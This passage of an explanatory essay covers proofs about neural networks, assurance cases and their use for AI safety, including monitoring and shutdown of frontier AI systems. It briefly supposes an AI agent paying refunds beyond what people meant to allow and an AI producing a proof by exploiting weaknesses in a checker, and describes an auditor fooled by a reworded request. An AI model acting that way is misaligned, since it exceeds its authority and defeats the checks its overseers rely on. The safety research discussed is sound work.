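| Also use the pattern in the attention weights | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Also simplify the attention calculation | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

The last column measures understanding by counting the numbers that someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour completely, assuming the strategy's description is right. Shorter proofs generally left fewer numbers unexplained but proved a lower accuracy. Among proofs that treated attention as following a single pattern, results were usually stronger for networks that followed that pattern more closely.

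These proofs are compact only compared with brute force. Reading two million operations at one a second would take about 70 eight-hour days. People can inspect the general argument and the description of the mechanism, but they still need a computer to check the rest.

The weaker results would also be a problem for many safety properties. A proof that a network is right on 95 per cent of inputs doesn't rule out errors on the other 5 per cent, even if the network is right on nearly all of them. But a loose bound is good enough if it falls within the safety limit. If a pump's controller never requests more than 60 millilitres per hour, a proof that it never requests more than 90 still shows that it respects a limit of 100.

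### Testing explanations with proofs

Trying to write a proof can show that an explanation is incomplete. Two groups of researchers had given different accounts of how small networks combine permutations. In one version of the task, the network receives two shuffles of five cards and has to output the single shuffle equivalent to doing one after the other. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) examined 100 networks trained on this task.

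Researchers wrote programs that take a network and a proposed explanation of it, and return a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. The programs must be sound for any explanation, so a wrong one can make the result useless but not false, just as a faulty tactic cannot make a sound kernel accept a false theorem.

When Wu and colleagues turned one of the earlier explanations into a proof, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of 0 per cent for every network. A proof based on their own, more detailed explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks and took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for brute force. It still guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks. Wu and colleagues examined these networks and found that many did not work as the explanation described.

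Researchers more commonly test an explanation by interfering with parts of a network and seeing how its output changes. This test had given encouraging results for the earlier explanation, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from a network that the explanation could not fit. The proof was a stricter test, although a guarantee of 0 per cent does not show that an explanation is wrong. The explanation may be partly right, or the people who turned it into a proof may have been more pessimistic than necessary.

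Even a good explanation can lead to a weak bound. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks that add numbers on a 59-hour clock. They found that one layer estimates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one per neuron. Using this explanation, they could prove that the estimate's relative error was at most 0.48 to 0.70, depending on the part of the calculation, but the actual errors were between 0.03 and 0.05. Errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, and the researchers did not know how to account for this without a much longer calculation.

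### Small errors in large networks

The same difficulty gets worse as networks get larger. Gross and colleagues tried replacing several parts of their networks with simple approximations, each with a small error. They did not know how the errors would combine, so they had to assume the worst combination. The resulting total was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors do not build up. One alternative they suggest is to estimate what typically happens, but that would not be a proof.

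Until recently, someone also had to write the general argument by hand for each kind of network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a recipe that could replace this work. It starts from a *crosscoder*, a second network trained to describe the activity in all of a model's layers with one shared list of features. If the description of one layer has an error of at most ε, the error at the next layer is at most

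Kε + e

where K limits how much the layer can magnify a difference, and e is the new error that the layer's own description adds. Suppose K is 2 and every layer adds an error of 0.01. After ten layers the bound is 0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1) = 10.23, more than a thousand times the error that any one layer adds.

The main experiments used a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The recipe gave meaningful bounds for single layers of one type but not for the whole model, and no one has yet used it to prove anything informative about any complete language model. Training the crosscoder differently helped concentrate each neuron's activity on one feature, which reduces one source of error. The trade-offs were similar in other models across a thousandfold range of sizes.

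People can also use proofs to test the features they read. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) describes a safety auditor who reads a model's active features to decide whether to block a request. The features for one sentence concern growing a pathogen. After a slight rewording, they concern workplace culture, and the auditor would let the request through. The features belong to a simpler network that stands in for part of the model and may not match it.

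Ladner and Althoff used a neural-network verifier to prove a limit on how far a layer of GPT-2, an early language model, and a stand-in for that layer can differ when words are replaced with synonyms. Retraining the stand-in for one layer reduced this limit by about 90 per cent, but they could still guarantee for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that the feature would stay active. This may be partly because GPT-2 itself is sensitive to synonyms, since swapping one word for a synonym changed its prediction of the next word 21 per cent of the time. They also had to start afresh at each layer, because verifiers cannot yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model.

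For small image classifiers, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* that part of a network, called a *circuit*, gives nearly the same outputs as the whole network for every input in a region. People could then study the circuit instead. Ideally, the circuit would be as small as possible, but a search that removes one component at a time can keep unnecessary ones. In the sum x₂ + x₁ − x₁, for example, removing either of the last two terms changes the result, but removing both does not, so the search would keep both. Hadad and colleagues describe methods that give stronger guarantees of minimality but require more computation.

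### What robustness proofs rely on

People can also start from a verifier's proof and try to find out what it depends on. *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks* (Banerjee, Singh and Singh, 2023) does this for the last layer of neurons before a classifier's output. When a verifier proves local robustness, it calculates a range of values for each of these neurons. Banerjee and colleagues disconnected as many of them as they could while the verifier could still prove the property. In one network that recognises digits, fewer than six of the 1,000 neurons were enough on average.

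They then mapped which pixels most influenced the most important neuron. In networks trained the ordinary way, both the object and the background mattered. Networks trained on deliberately altered images depended more on the object. One method of training networks to be easier to verify removed most of the background's influence, but also that of some useful parts of the object. These comparisons were made by looking at the maps, and the technique doesn't work on networks for large photographs because the verifiers it relies on can't handle them.

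The few neurons left after disconnecting the others do not amount to a short proof about the original network. For example, disconnecting the second unit of the two-unit network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) leaves only ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which cannot be negative. But only the second unit can make y negative, so a proof about the full network still has to account for it.

### Proving which inputs fix a decision

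A *verified explanation* is a set of input features whose values are enough to determine a network's decision. If those values stay the same, changing the other features within a stated limit does not change the decision.

Suppose that y in the two-unit network is one class's lead over another, and both inputs are 0.5. If x₂ stays at 0.5, y is at least 0.5 for every x₁ between 0 and 1, so x₂ alone is a verified explanation of the decision. The input x₁ alone is not, because if only x₁ stays at 0.5, x₂ can fall to 0 and remove the lead.

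For an image, an algorithm usually starts with all the pixels fixed and uses a verifier to check whether it can let them vary, one or several at a time, without changing the network's answer. It has to check pixels together as well as separately, because two pixels that don't affect the answer when varied alone may change it when varied together. The explanation it produces also depends on the order in which it checks the pixels. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which fixing x₁ alone determines the decision, and so does fixing x₂ and x₃ together. Neither explanation contains an unnecessary feature, so it would be a mistake to call either one the only reason for the decision.

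Finding the smallest explanation is even harder than verifying a network. According to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026), the problem is Σ₂ᴾ-hard for general networks, which computer scientists believe makes it harder than NP-complete problems. The task is much easier for networks that process each input separately and add the results. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) describes a method for these networks in which the number of verifier queries grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs.

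The largest networks in these studies are modest. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) explained the decisions of a digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLU units, which its developers had trained to be easy to verify. A standard explanation took about four hours per image. The verifier often ran out of time on a pixel, and the algorithm then had to keep that pixel in the explanation even though it might not have mattered.

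De Palma and colleagues therefore introduced a new kind of explanation that separates pixels that can change the answer from those whose effect the verifier could not determine. They tested only three images on this network, and each took about 74 minutes. On average, 207 of the 784 pixels fell in the first group and 249 in the second. The first group sometimes suggests how one digit could turn into another, but the two groups together cover more than half the image, which makes the explanation hard to read.

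Faster methods use less precise verifiers. For a traffic-sign classifier, Boumazouza and colleagues' method took 7.4 seconds to find explanations averaging 322 pixels, while an earlier method took 185 seconds to find ones averaging 338. A final check with a more precise verifier removed none of the 322 pixels, but for one digit classifier it reduced the average from 122 to 114. All the explanations are sound, but one may be long because the verifier is imprecise rather than because the decision is complex.

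### Does understanding a proof make its conclusion more certain?

Suppose a verifier proves that a pump's controller never requests more than 100 millilitres per hour when all the sensor readings are in range, and the proof splits the problem into a million cases. An engineer then works out that the controller's network just multiplies the pressure reading by 1.25. The sensor's highest reading is 80, and 1.25 × 80 = 100, so the engineer has a one-line proof of the same theorem.

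The verifier's proof, if valid, already establishes the theorem, but the short proof shows the engineer that the limit depends entirely on the range of the pressure sensor, and that a new sensor reading up to 120 would allow requests of 150. The engineer should also be alarmed, because high pressure may mean that the tube is blocked, and this controller responds by requesting more of the drug. The pump is dangerous even though the theorem is true, and anyone who read only the verdict of the million-case proof would have missed the danger.

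Robustness proofs that depend on background pixels are as valid as the others for the small changes they cover. But someone who knows about this dependence should expect errors when the same object appears in a different setting, and no theorem about small changes rules out those errors.

A readable proof can justify more confidence in the theorem itself because a person can check it too. Verifiers and checkers have bugs, and a person who follows the short argument is unlikely to make the same mistake as the program. This second check is most useful when the verifier produced no certificate, and it adds little if several independent checkers have already accepted the proof.

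However, feeling that one understands a proof is not much evidence that one does. The earlier accounts of the card-shuffling networks were readable, and their authors had tested them, but they were only partly right. If the engineer is wrong about the factor of 1.25, the short proof does not apply to the actual network, and its clarity may discourage people from checking. Compact proofs guard against this by using the explanation to calculate the guarantee. An explanation that does not fit the network gives a weak guarantee, so the engineer discovers the problem before relying on the explanation.

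## How much can a proof add to the safety argument for a whole system?

A theorem about the infusion pump's cap function covers one small part of a device that also has a motor, a battery, tubing and a human operator. A hospital needs to know whether the whole pump is safe enough to use. Engineers often answer such questions with an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) lists carmaking, railway signalling, nuclear power, defence, and oil and gas among the industries whose standards or regulations require one.

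### Where the theorem fits

An assurance case starts from a *top claim*, such as "this pump is acceptably safe for adult patients on a ward". Subclaims support the top claim, more detailed subclaims support those, and evidence, such as test results, supports the most detailed ones. At each step the authors have to explain why the lower claims establish the higher one.

One branch of the pump's case might argue that the pump will not deliver a dangerous overdose:

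| Subclaim | Evidence | Can a proof settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| The code meets its specification, which limits the rate to 100 | A machine-checked theorem | Yes, if the checker works |
| A pump that meets the specification gives safe doses | Clinical data, and nurses' review of the specification | No |
| The processor, motor and sensors behave as the model describes | Bench tests and maintenance records | No |
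| These are the only ways an overdose could happen | Hazard analysis and incident reports | No |

The last row is a *side-claim*, a condition that must hold for the reasoning step to be valid. If it is false, the conclusion can be false even when the other three claims are true. For example, gravity can pull the drug through the tube while the motor is off, however good the software is. Side-claims are central to Assurance 2.0, a stricter style of assurance case that safety engineer Robin Bloomfield and computer scientist John Rushby proposed in a 2020 paper of the same name.

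Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that engineers do the complicated logic outside the safety argument and bring in only the result, as evidence for a claim such as "source code x satisfies specification y". They also distinguish between what someone measured and what the measurement is useful for. "The checker accepted this file" is a measurement. To get from there to "the code in the pump meets its specification", the engineers need further claims about the checker and about whether the file describes the code they shipped.

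### Adding up the doubts

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much each part matters. Leave the side-claim aside for now, and suppose that the engineers have these doubts about the rest:

| What could be wrong | Chance | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| The checker accepted a bad proof | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| The specification allows something dangerous | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| The model of the pump's hardware and surroundings is wrong | 1 in 20 | 5% |

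The total doubt is at most

0.01% + 2% + 5% = 7.01%

A perfect checker would lower this only to 7%. Halving the doubt about the specification would lower it to 6.01%, a reduction a hundred times as large.

The proof is still useful. If the engineers had only tested the code, they might have put the chance that it breaks its specification at 10%, and the total would have been 17%. The proof reduces that 10% to 0.01%. Once they have a well-checked proof, though, they should spend their next month on the specification or the hardware.

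The sum does not assume that the three problems are independent, because the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong can never exceed the sum of their separate chances. If they were independent, the chance would be

1 − 0.9999 × 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 6.91%

If they overlapped as much as possible, it would be 5%. The sum assumes that the pump is safe if none of the three has gone wrong, which depends on the side-claim that the engineers have thought of every hazard. A further doubt of 1 in 20 about that claim would raise the total to 12.01%. The sum also assumes that every mistake makes the pump unsafe, but a pump may well be safe even if the model of its motor is slightly wrong.

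Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend this sum for assurance cases in general. In December 2025 they changed their minds. Confidence calculated this way keeps falling as an argument gets longer, and the sum takes almost no account of how the claims are related. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give an example with three subclaims, held with confidence 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

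| How the subclaims support the conclusion | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|
| All are necessary, and they may be related in any way | At least 0.55 |
| All are necessary, and they are independent | 0.612 |
| Each builds on the ones before it | 0.761 |
| Each supports the conclusion in a different way, with independent doubts | 0.997 |

(The third row uses higher figures for the second and third subclaims, 0.89 and 0.95, because it supposes that the earlier ones are true.)

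The pump's safety argument depends on all three subclaims, so the sum of their doubts is a reasonable bound. Someone who used the last formula by mistake would get a doubt of one in ten million.

The last formula may not suit a proof and a set of successful tests for the same code, because the two may share a weakness. People usually work out the correct test answers from the specification, so if the specification is wrong, the proof and the tests can both succeed on a dangerous pump. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the problem for testing with a model in which the program and the expected test results both depend on the specification. With probabilities they admit they made up, an incorrect system passes its tests 33 per cent of the time. The figure falls to 13 per cent if the engineers test only when they have high confidence that the specification is good enough to derive tests from.

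### What a proof does for testing

A proof can make tests more informative as well as gain support from them. Bloomfield and Rushby explain this with the example of passenger aircraft, whose critical systems may fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take roughly a billion hours, or around 115,000 years. If all we know about a system is that it has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n without failing is only about 50 per cent.

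If someone already has good reason to be 95 per cent confident that the system contains no critical faults, they can conclude much more from the same test. After n hours without a failure, they can expect about another 10n hours without one. Aircraft makers can therefore start with justified confidence in a few planes for a few months, and extend it as those planes fly safely.

A proof can help provide that initial confidence. But a critical fault may come from the specification or the hardware, so a proof about the code is not enough to reach 95 per cent confidence. In the invented example, the engineers can count on only 93 per cent, even if the checker is perfect and they are certain that no hazard was missed.

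### Where would the numbers come from?

Nobody has counted how many of 10,000 safety proofs turned out to be bad. Engineers may learn something about the motor from earlier pumps, but much less about a newly written specification. The figures are therefore *subjective probabilities*, which measure how strongly somebody believes something. If the engineers can only put the doubt about the environment model between 1% and 20%, the total could be anywhere from 3.01% to 22.01%, a range so wide that the checker's 0.01% doesn't matter.

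Methods for combining confidence figures have a poor record. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA tested 12 of them by slightly altering the examples their inventors had used, and found that every one could give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby, who report this finding, think their own method avoids the problem because people first check the logic of the argument separately. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can also manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour.

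Numbers can still be useful, because people may interpret words differently. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Bay of Pigs invasion, before which officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. They also give an example of numbers misleading people. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers had serious worries about the space shuttle's seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

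Most practitioners seem to side with the sceptics. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases, and they generally preferred methods that don't use numbers. They most commonly gained confidence through review by other people, a deliberate search for objections, and checklists. The interviewees came from the researchers' own professional contacts, so they may not be typical.

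The pump calculation is still useful for deciding what to work on. Its main conclusion, that improving the checker further would achieve little, holds for any figures that make the checker by far the smallest source of doubt. It would not hold if an AI system had produced the proof by searching for weaknesses in the checker.

### Should the argument itself be formal?

If a proof assistant can catch mistakes in a derivation, perhaps it could also catch mistakes in an assurance case. The dispute over this is partly about the difference between *deductive* steps, where the conclusion must be true if the subclaims are, and *inductive* steps, where the subclaims only make the conclusion likely.

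*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) argued that every reasoning step should be deductive, which would confine uncertainty to the evidence. There is no agreed way to judge whether an inductive step is good enough. Authors who want to believe their system is safe may also pad an inductive step with reassuring material that lengthens the argument without clearly improving it. For a deductive step, reviewers have a definite question to answer, which is whether the subclaims could all be true and the conclusion false.

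A *defeater* is a reason to doubt that a claim follows from its subclaims. In Rushby's example, the claim is that an aircraft's software requirements correctly reflect the requirements for the whole system. A reviewer might imagine a software requirement ending in an "otherwise" clause that specifies behaviour the system requirements never mention. The people making the argument then have to show that one of their subclaims rules this out, or repair the argument.

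In Assurance 2.0, the people who write a safety argument record each doubt about it, called a *defeater*, and their answer to it. They may leave some doubts unresolved, but only after examining them and deciding that the risk is negligible. They can also ask a separate team to write a *countercase*, which argues that the system is unsafe.

Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* challenged the idea that making safety arguments formal does any good. It surveyed 20 papers that proposed doing so in some form. Six claimed or implied that checking an argument by machine would justify more confidence in its conclusion, but none of the 20 offered substantial evidence of a benefit.

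Graydon also gave an example of a faulty argument that a program would accept: Desert Bank is a bank, and banks are next to rivers, so Desert Bank is next to a river. The program would miss the error because "bank" is the same symbol throughout. An assurance case for the pump could go wrong in the same way if "rate" meant the requested rate in one claim and the delivered rate in another.

Mistakes like this seem to be more common than mistakes of pure logic. An earlier review of three real safety arguments found 45 instances of faulty reasoning, including 16 claims supported by the wrong reasons, ten ambiguous uses of language and five omissions of key evidence. Graydon pointed out that none of the review's seven kinds of mistake was strictly a matter of logical form. Formal notation may also be unreadable to managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors, who may make a dangerous change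 to a system if they misunderstand why it is safe.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Rushby himself had called the benefits of formal arguments a hypothesis for experiments to test, and Graydon gave him credit for it. Assurance 2.0 also uses very little formal logic. Its software checks that the parts of an argument connect properly but does not interpret the claims, so people still have to judge every step.

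Researchers still disagree about whether insisting on deductive steps helps reviewers. Graydon noted that authors can turn an inductive argument into a deductive one by changing "we looked for hazards adequately" to "we have identified all the hazards", which only moves the uncertainty elsewhere. Rushby could agree but reply that this is the purpose, because a reviewer can now see a bold claim about hazards and ask for the evidence. That reply seems right for the pump, where the side-claim in the last row of the table is the one most worth arguing about. Experiments are needed to show whether reviewers in general find more mistakes this way.

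Graydon proposed several experiments. In one, volunteers would review the same argument with and without having to look for errors of logic, to measure how much time a machine could save them by doing that check. Another would compare how well people from different professions understood formal and informal versions of an argument.

Later work has shown that formal assurance cases are feasible, but not how much a proof adds to them. *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues, 2020) presents a language inside Isabelle for writing assurance cases that combine theorems with other evidence. Isabelle checks that the case is well formed and consistent, and that each claim is traceable to its support. The paper applies the language to Tokeneer, a secure entry system that researchers use as a test case.

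In *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026), language models wrote specifications and Rocq proofs for 259 functions from C libraries, including industrial cryptographic code. The proofs show that, under stated assumptions, the functions never misuse memory. People then reviewed whether the formal specifications matched the intended requirements, which took an estimated ten minutes to eight hours for each of the seven cases. If those estimates are right, reviewing a specification is practical for small libraries, but the estimates don't measure how many mistakes the reviewers missed.

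AI systems can now write assurance cases too. Bloomfield (2026), one of the creators of Assurance 2.0, warns in *Understanding* that automation may produce coherent documents about systems that nobody understands. People tend to think they understand a complicated system until someone asks them to explain it step by step. Bloomfield therefore proposes that those responsible for a decision write a personal statement, open to challenge by others, of what they understand about the system, its risks and the remaining doubts. For the pump, a manager who could write only that Lean had accepted the proof would not be ready to approve it.

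### How aviation treats results that engineers do not inspect

Aviation regulators have long had to decide when engineers may rely on a tool's output without checking it. Their main guidelines for aircraft software, DO-178C, set more *objectives*, or things that developers have to accomplish, for software whose failure would be more serious. Rushby gives the numbers:

| Software level | Objectives | Objectives that need independent checking |
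|---|---|---|
| A, where failure could be catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | 69 | 21 |
| C | 62 | 8 |
| D | 26 | 5 |

DO-333, a supplement on formal methods, lets developers use formal analysis in place of some reviews and tests. But they must justify that the method is sound, and state and justify the assumptions behind each analysis, including those about the computer that will run the software. A proof therefore counts toward particular objectives, and developers still have to meet the rest.

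If developers use a tool to replace or automate a required activity and do not check its output in another way, they have to *qualify* it, which means producing evidence that it works for that purpose. The rules are strictest for a tool that could put an error into the aircraft's software, such as a compiler, and more lenient for a tool that could only fail to detect one. Developers who check every certificate with a simple program therefore need to qualify only that program.

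The record of aircraft software is encouraging. Rushby wrote in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious aircraft incident to software that failed to meet its requirements, although they had traced some to faulty requirements. But it is hard to tell how much the guidelines contributed to this record. Graydon and Holloway say in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work, or even what it would mean for them to work. DO-178C also does not explain why its objectives should be enough, so it is difficult to judge whether a new method is an adequate substitute.

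Neural networks fit these rules badly because developers have to trace each part of the software back to a requirement, and nobody can do that for an individual weight. In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed "learning assurance" for such systems, which covers the training data, the training process and how the trained network performs on new inputs. A proof of local robustness could be part of the evidence, but it would not show whether the training data represented the conditions in which the aircraft flies.

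### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to make a similar argument for advanced AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a family of approaches with three parts:

- A *world model* describes how the AI system's actions could affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states a property that the system should have.
- A *verifier* produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

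These correspond to the three doubts in the pump calculation, and the guarantee has the same limitation. Suppose a verifier shows that the chance of a disaster is at most one in a million if the world model is right, and people think there is a 5 per cent chance that the model is wrong. Without knowing what happens when it is wrong, they can conclude only that the chance of a disaster is at most about 5.0001 per cent. If they also had good reason to think that a wrong model would lead to disaster only one time in a hundred, the figure would fall to about 0.05 per cent. In both cases, nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the chance that the world model is wrong.

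Two of the three parts are hard to get right. Krentsel and colleagues, writing about AI agents that produce software, explain why it is so difficult to specify what people want. People can often judge a particular action more easily than they can state a general rule, and they change their minds as they see what a system does. For example, a company may realise that refunds need human approval only after its AI agent has paid out a four-figure sum. A program that predicted people's judgements could match every past judgement and still be wrong about the next one.

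A world model that is accurate on the day of the proof can become wrong later, when someone updates a driver or replaces a part. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of models that AI systems use for planning, concludes that accurate predictions are not enough to show that such a model is safe to use. Errors can also enter through the system's observations, its memory, or the way it evaluates plans and carries them out, and they can persist when the system learns from the results.

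Dalrymple and colleagues have a partial answer. They ask for a model of the world that is detailed enough for the specification, not a complete one, and that errs on the side of caution where possible. A cautious model of the nurse, for example, would allow any sequence of button presses. If the pump never exceeds its limit whatever the nurse does, nobody has to predict the nurse's behaviour.

A cautious model of the nurse, in which the nurse might press any button, works well for showing that something never happens. It is much less useful for showing that the patient gets enough of the drug, because the nurse might switch the pump off. An AI system that gives advice, negotiates or does research has most of its effects through people, and a model that allowed those people to do anything would rarely support a useful guarantee. Even the cautious model of the nurse is incomplete if the nurse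 can open the pump and move the syringe by hand.

Another response is to improve the models. The British research agency ARIA has funded work on guaranteed safe AI through its Safeguarded AI programme. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn models which programs can also analyse formally, and correct those models as they gain experience. It cites earlier work in which researchers measured how far a simplified model departed from the environment it described. Such a measurement could replace a guess such as "1 in 20", at least for environments similar to those measured. The proposal is still largely a vision of what such agents could do.

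Krentsel and colleagues suggest a less ambitious approach, in which people watch how the system behaves in use and revise the specification and the model when someone objects to the results. Incident reports serve this purpose for the pump. The approach is less reassuring for an AI system whose first serious mistake could be a disaster.

### Safety cases for advanced AI

Assurance cases for today's most capable AI systems include many claims that a proof cannot settle. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to a published template for arguing that an AI system does not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The argument is mainly that the system cannot help attackers much. They found that 95 per cent confidence in the conclusion of a small seven-part fragment would require about 99.3 per cent confidence in each part,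 and they doubted that anyone could achieve this for claims about future events.

One step of their argument shows how much a proof might add. The claim is that a system that has become dangerous will be offline within a week. It rests on three subclaims, with estimates of how likely each is to hold:

| Subclaim | Estimated confidence |
|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new kind of cyberattack within a day | 48% |
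| The company updates its safety case within five days of that | 81% |
| The company takes the system offline within a day if it is no longer safe | 56% |

Each subclaim assumes that the earlier ones hold, so Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the figures and get about 22 per cent. If engineers proved the shutdown software correct, and this raised the last figure to 100 per cent, the result would still be only about 39 per cent. Even that overstates the proof's effect, because someone at the company also has to decide to shut the system down.

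Proofs have better prospects for narrow claims about the software around an AI model. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts from industry, government and civil society ranked formal verification of security properties ninth among the most important areas of work. They had in mind mechanisms that provably prevent specific dangerous actions, such as an AI system copying data out without permission. (One author co-founded a startup that develops tools for overseeing AI agents, and the paper discloses that this recommendation could benefit the startup.) "No data leaves this computer except through this program" is much easier to specify than "the AI system is harmless", and engineers can prove it without understanding the AI model. They would still have to inspect the computer to show that it has no other connection to the outside world.
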